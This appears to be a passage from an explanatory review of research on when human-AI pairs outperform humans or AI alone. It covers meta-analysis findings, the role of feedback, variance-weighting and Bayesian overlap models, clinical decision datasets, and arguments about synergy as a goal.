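The update draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but fewer than one in ten of them included a score for the AI alone. There are now hundreds of papers on whether AI helps people, but only 54 experiments on whether the people help the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies that also found synergy less often than its researchers had expected.

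AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from screening papers to copying out the numbers. A model from another developer rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes among the results it checked. These samples are small, but the conclusion does not depend on a few odd results, since leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall only to −0.20.

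Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The chest X-ray results also favoured dividing the work. The synergy finding is only suggestive, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

The update also casts some doubt on the idea that creative tasks especially suit human-AI pairs. AI alone did much better than people at making decisions, but only about as well at creating things. So pairs may have done better on creative tasks in the earlier analysis partly because AI had less of a lead there. If so, that advantage will shrink as models get better at writing and illustration.

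The update included only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review takes months or years, so most of the models it covers are older than the ones people use now. A newer model would probably raise the scores of both the pair and the machine alone, but the earlier results suggest that the machine's score would rise more.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

The typical experiment gives people little chance to learn how the machine performs. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded how the experiments in all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis were run. A participant usually had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers included any outcome feedback, which shows participants the right answer after each case. Without it, participants could not tell whether the machine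 had been right when they disagreed with it.

Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback, and did so again for the experiments in which the AI explained its answers.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments with AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

This could be why explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 analysis. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer does harm if nobody finds out that the answer was wrong, but someone who finds out can learn which explanations to distrust.

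The evidence is thin, however. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24 comparisons, and the true figure could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may have produced more synergy for another reason. Berger and colleagues checked the other features recorded in the 2024 analysis, one at a time, and studies with feedback still showed more synergy, but the studies may differ in ways nobody recorded. They say that only experiments that vary the feedback can settle whether it causes the difference.

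Whether the pair beats the machine alone also depends on what the person learns. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more often, provided the task gave them useful signals. But someone who always follows a stronger machine can only match it. To do better, the person has to learn when not to follow it, which is harder.

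Workplaces often give as little feedback as the experiments did. A radiologist who disagrees with a classifier may never learn what the biopsy showed. If Berger and colleagues are right, sending radiologists those results could increase synergy more than buying a better classifier, and this would be easy to test.

### When an average beats the machine

A simple model shows how well a person has to judge the machine to improve on its estimates. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the price of a house. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, so knowing the machine's error doesn't help predict the person's. *Variance* is the average squared error, so lower is better. In this invented example, the person's variance is 4 and the machine's is 1.

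If the final estimate gives weight *w* to the person and 1 − *w* to the machine, its variance is

*w*² × 4 + (1 − *w*)² × 1

The variance is smallest when *w* is 0.2, where it equals 0.8. This is better than the machine alone, even though the person's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's, because independent errors partly cancel. But if the person gives both answers equal weight, *w* is 0.5 and the variance is 1.25, which is worse than the machine alone.

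Now suppose the machine is less accurate, with a variance of 2.

| | Machine's variance is 1 | Machine's variance is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4 | 4 |
| Machine alone | 1 | 2 |
| Plain average | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Ideal weighting | 0.8 | 1.33 |

With this machine, the plain average wins. The general rule follows from the formula. Write *V*ₚ for the person's variance and *V*ₘ for the machine's. The variance of the plain average is (*V*ₚ + *V*ₘ) ÷ 4, and this is below *V*ₘ only if

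*V*ₚ < 3*V*ₘ

Averaging the person's estimate with the machine's beats the machine alone only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the machine's (that is, if the person's variance is less than three times the machine's).

People need not weight the two estimates equally. For any fixed weight, the combination beats the machine as long as the person's share is less than twice the ideal share. In the first example the ideal share is 20 per cent, so any share below 40 per cent works. But if the machine's variance falls to 0.1, the ideal share is about 2.4 per cent and the limit is just under 5. A person would then have to defer almost completely to avoid making the estimate worse, and even the ideal share would reduce the variance only from 0.1 to 0.098.

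If people always split the difference between their own estimate and the machine's, that alone would produce the pattern in the pooled experiments, and weaker performers need not be foolish. People would achieve synergy with a machine as accurate as they are, or with a less accurate one whose variance is under three times theirs, but not with one that is far better. They would still gain more over their own unaided score from the better machine.

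The gain from blending the two estimates depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent. If the errors in the first example have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weight for the person falls from 20 per cent to zero, and no blend can beat the machine. The person might be just as accurate as before, but the machine's estimate already contains everything they know.

### How much the person already knows

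*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around this kind of shared information. It defines the value of a piece of information as how much the best possible use of it would reduce the expected error. The measure that matters to a person getting help is the *marginal value*, the further reduction from adding the machine's information to what the person already has.

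The value a machine adds to a person's work can be much larger or much smaller than its value alone. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A doctor and a machine, using unrelated evidence, each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has given a verdict and it is positive, the patient's chance of having the disease is 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both verdicts are positive, the chance is 83 per cent, which may be high enough. If the machine had relied on the same features of the same scan as the doctor, its agreement would have added almost nothing.

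The benefit that a person actually gets is then

gain over the person alone = marginal value − cost of misusing the information

If people used the machine perfectly, the second term would be zero and the machine's information could never make their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues study people who misuse that information through correlation neglect, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays.

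To measure the shared information, they imagine that the world contains many small clues, some seen by the person and some by the machine. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person has also seen. At an overlap of 0.8, the person already knows four fifths of what the machine reports but treats all of it as new.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between what a person and a machine know depends mostly on the field. If a machine learns from medical records, and doctors already know 60 per cent of what the records contain, a better machine extracts more from the records, but doctors still know about 60 per cent of what it extracts. The overlap would change if the machine got a new source, such as a sensor that doctors do not have. Otherwise it stays about the same, so the researchers can hold it fixed and see what happens as the machine improves.

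There are three patterns. The table applies their formulas to three levels of overlap. It gives the machine's accuracy as *precision* (one divided by the variance), with the person's precision set to 1. General background knowledge is also assumed to have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
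| 0.67 | up to 0.68 | from 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, the machine provides more new clues than shared ones, and even a weak machine helps. Between one half and a second threshold, which is 0.75 for these values, a weak machine does harm because it adds few new clues, while the person counts the shared ones twice and becomes too confident. A stronger machine adds enough new clues to outweigh this, so the pair is best over some range of machine strength. Above the second threshold that range disappears, and as the machine improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone.

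All three patterns end with the machine acting alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The reason is similar to the one in the averaging example. As the machine improves, it uses more of the clues the person has, so the person has fewer private clues to add. But the person still counts the shared clues a second time, and eventually the harm from this outweighs the benefit of the private clues.

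The conclusion depends on both conditions in the model. If there is no overlap, the person is right to treat the machine's information as new, and the pair is always best. If there is some overlap but the person allows for it correctly, the pair is still best as long as the person has any information the machine lacks. The outcome that the model shows to be inevitable therefore results from a mistake that people might learn to avoid.

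Learning to avoid correlation neglect may get harder as machines improve, because a better machine makes fewer mistakes to learn from. People who supervise partly automated cars have the same problem. Even with perfect use, the pair's advantage over the machine alone can become so small that nobody would pay for it. If the machine has a variance of 0.1 alone and 0.098 with an expert, an employer would have reason to let the expert go even without correlation neglect.

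Nobody has yet measured overlap in a real workplace, so the thresholds can't be applied to any particular job. The model may also overestimate people, because it assumes they know exactly how accurate the machine is. The radiologists, for example, gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Even without exact thresholds, the model supports training the machine on what people miss, as Moehring recommends for radiology.

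### Seven clinical datasets

When a doctor and a machine disagree about whether a bone is broken, the doctor can't average the two answers and usually has to choose one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when choosing between the answers to yes-or-no questions leads to synergy. They assume nothing about how people think, and only record whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right.

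Suppose first that the person never changes an answer that the machine agrees with. Then only disagreements matter, and synergy requires two things:

- When the person sticks to their answer against the machine, they are right more often than wrong.
- When the person switches to the machine's answer, the machine is right more often than wrong.

These conditions are necessary and sufficient, as counting the cases shows. When the person and the machine disagree, the pair gains one case over the machine alone each time the person rightly keeps their own answer, and loses one each time they wrongly keep it. Similarly, the pair gains one case over the person alone each time the person rightly switches to the machine's answer, and loses one each time they wrongly switch. If the person sometimes abandons an answer that both had given, the resulting gains and losses count in both comparisons.

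Campagner and colleagues tested this on seven datasets in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The last two columns count the times that doctors kept their first answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Doctors' first answer | AI alone | Doctors' final answer | Rightly stuck to it | Wrongly stuck to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
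| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Knee injuries | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |

The first three tasks produced synergy and the last four did not. All seven met the condition on switching, so the condition on sticking to an answer determined which tasks produced synergy. The doctors were the stronger partner in the first three tasks and the AI was in the other four, as we would expect from the meta-analysis.

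In the four failures, doctors mainly relied on the AI too little. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But in their own counts, doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, at least as often as in the successes, where the figures ranged from 64 to 90 per cent. When the doctors had been wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction in only 16 to 41 per cent of cases. A stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so the same reluctance to change their answers makes doctors miss more correct ones.

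For the knee injuries, the doctor, the AI or both were right in 95 per cent of cases, so there was potential for synergy, but the final answers were right in only 77 per cent. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a team that always picks one of its members' answers can never do better than an imaginary judge who picks the better answer every time. Picking could therefore have been right in at most 95 per cent of cases, and no real doctor would come close to that. This limit does not apply to numerical estimates, which can be averaged. If a house is worth $300,000, and the person estimates $280,000 and the machine $310,000, their average of $295,000 is closer than either estimate.

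There are only seven datasets, and they differ in more than whether the doctor or the AI was stronger. The AI was simulated in all four failures, while two of the three successes used a real system. Doctors may have good reason to distrust simulated errors that no real program would make. The doctors also looked at every case twice, which can improve an answer even without help. In the spinal fracture data, which showed the largest gain, the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 14 readings, and the doctor's final answer was right in 10 of those.

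### Whether synergy is worth aiming for

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that synergy, where a person and a machine together beat either alone, is a poor goal but can be good evidence. They use cases like that of a machine that reads every scan perfectly. No pair can do better, but a doctor who always accepts the machine's answer will serve patients perfectly well. If a pair has regularly beaten both of its members, that is a reason to trust the way they work together. Other reasons are just as important, including proper testing, trained users and checks for declining performance.

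Critics have several complaints about synergy as a standard. It is relative, so two partners who are both bad at a task can achieve it by being slightly less bad together. An overall score can hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse. And nobody can tell during a decision whether the pair will do better, because that requires knowing the right answer. This last complaint is the weakest, since it applies to every measure of accuracy. A hospital choosing a procedure for its next thousand patients has to rely on how the procedure worked for earlier patients.

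Their complaint about cost is stronger. They imagine a forensic laboratory in which a certified examiner and a voice-recognition program compare recordings of robbers with recordings of suspects. Both are accurate within the program's tested limits, and together they are very slightly better. But the examiner has to document every extra check well enough to defend it in court, so the slight improvement delays other investigations. Ferrario and colleagues propose counting synergy as efficient only if

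improvement in accuracy > *r* × cost of working together

where *r* is the smallest improvement that the institution will accept for each unit of cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and a pair gets 955, but the person spends ten minutes on each case. Each extra correct answer then costs about 33 hours of work. That could be a bargain for cancers and would be absurd for hotel reviews.

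A person can be worth having even when the pair is less accurate than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some errors are rare but extremely costly. If a machine makes 20 errors that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $1 million, while a pair makes 30 of the $1,000 errors and no disastrous one, the pair makes more mistakes but loses $30,000 instead of $1.02 million. An experiment that measured only the percentage of correct answers would show only that the pair did worse. Experiments with 30 cases per person are too short to show whether people catch the disastrous errors.

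Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because companies would then pursue it at the expense of everything else. In the averaging example, a company could meet such a requirement by buying the worse machine. A person who averages their estimate with that of the machine whose variance is 2 achieves synergy, with a combined variance of 1.5. The same person doesn't achieve synergy with the better machine, even though the combined variance falls to 1.25.
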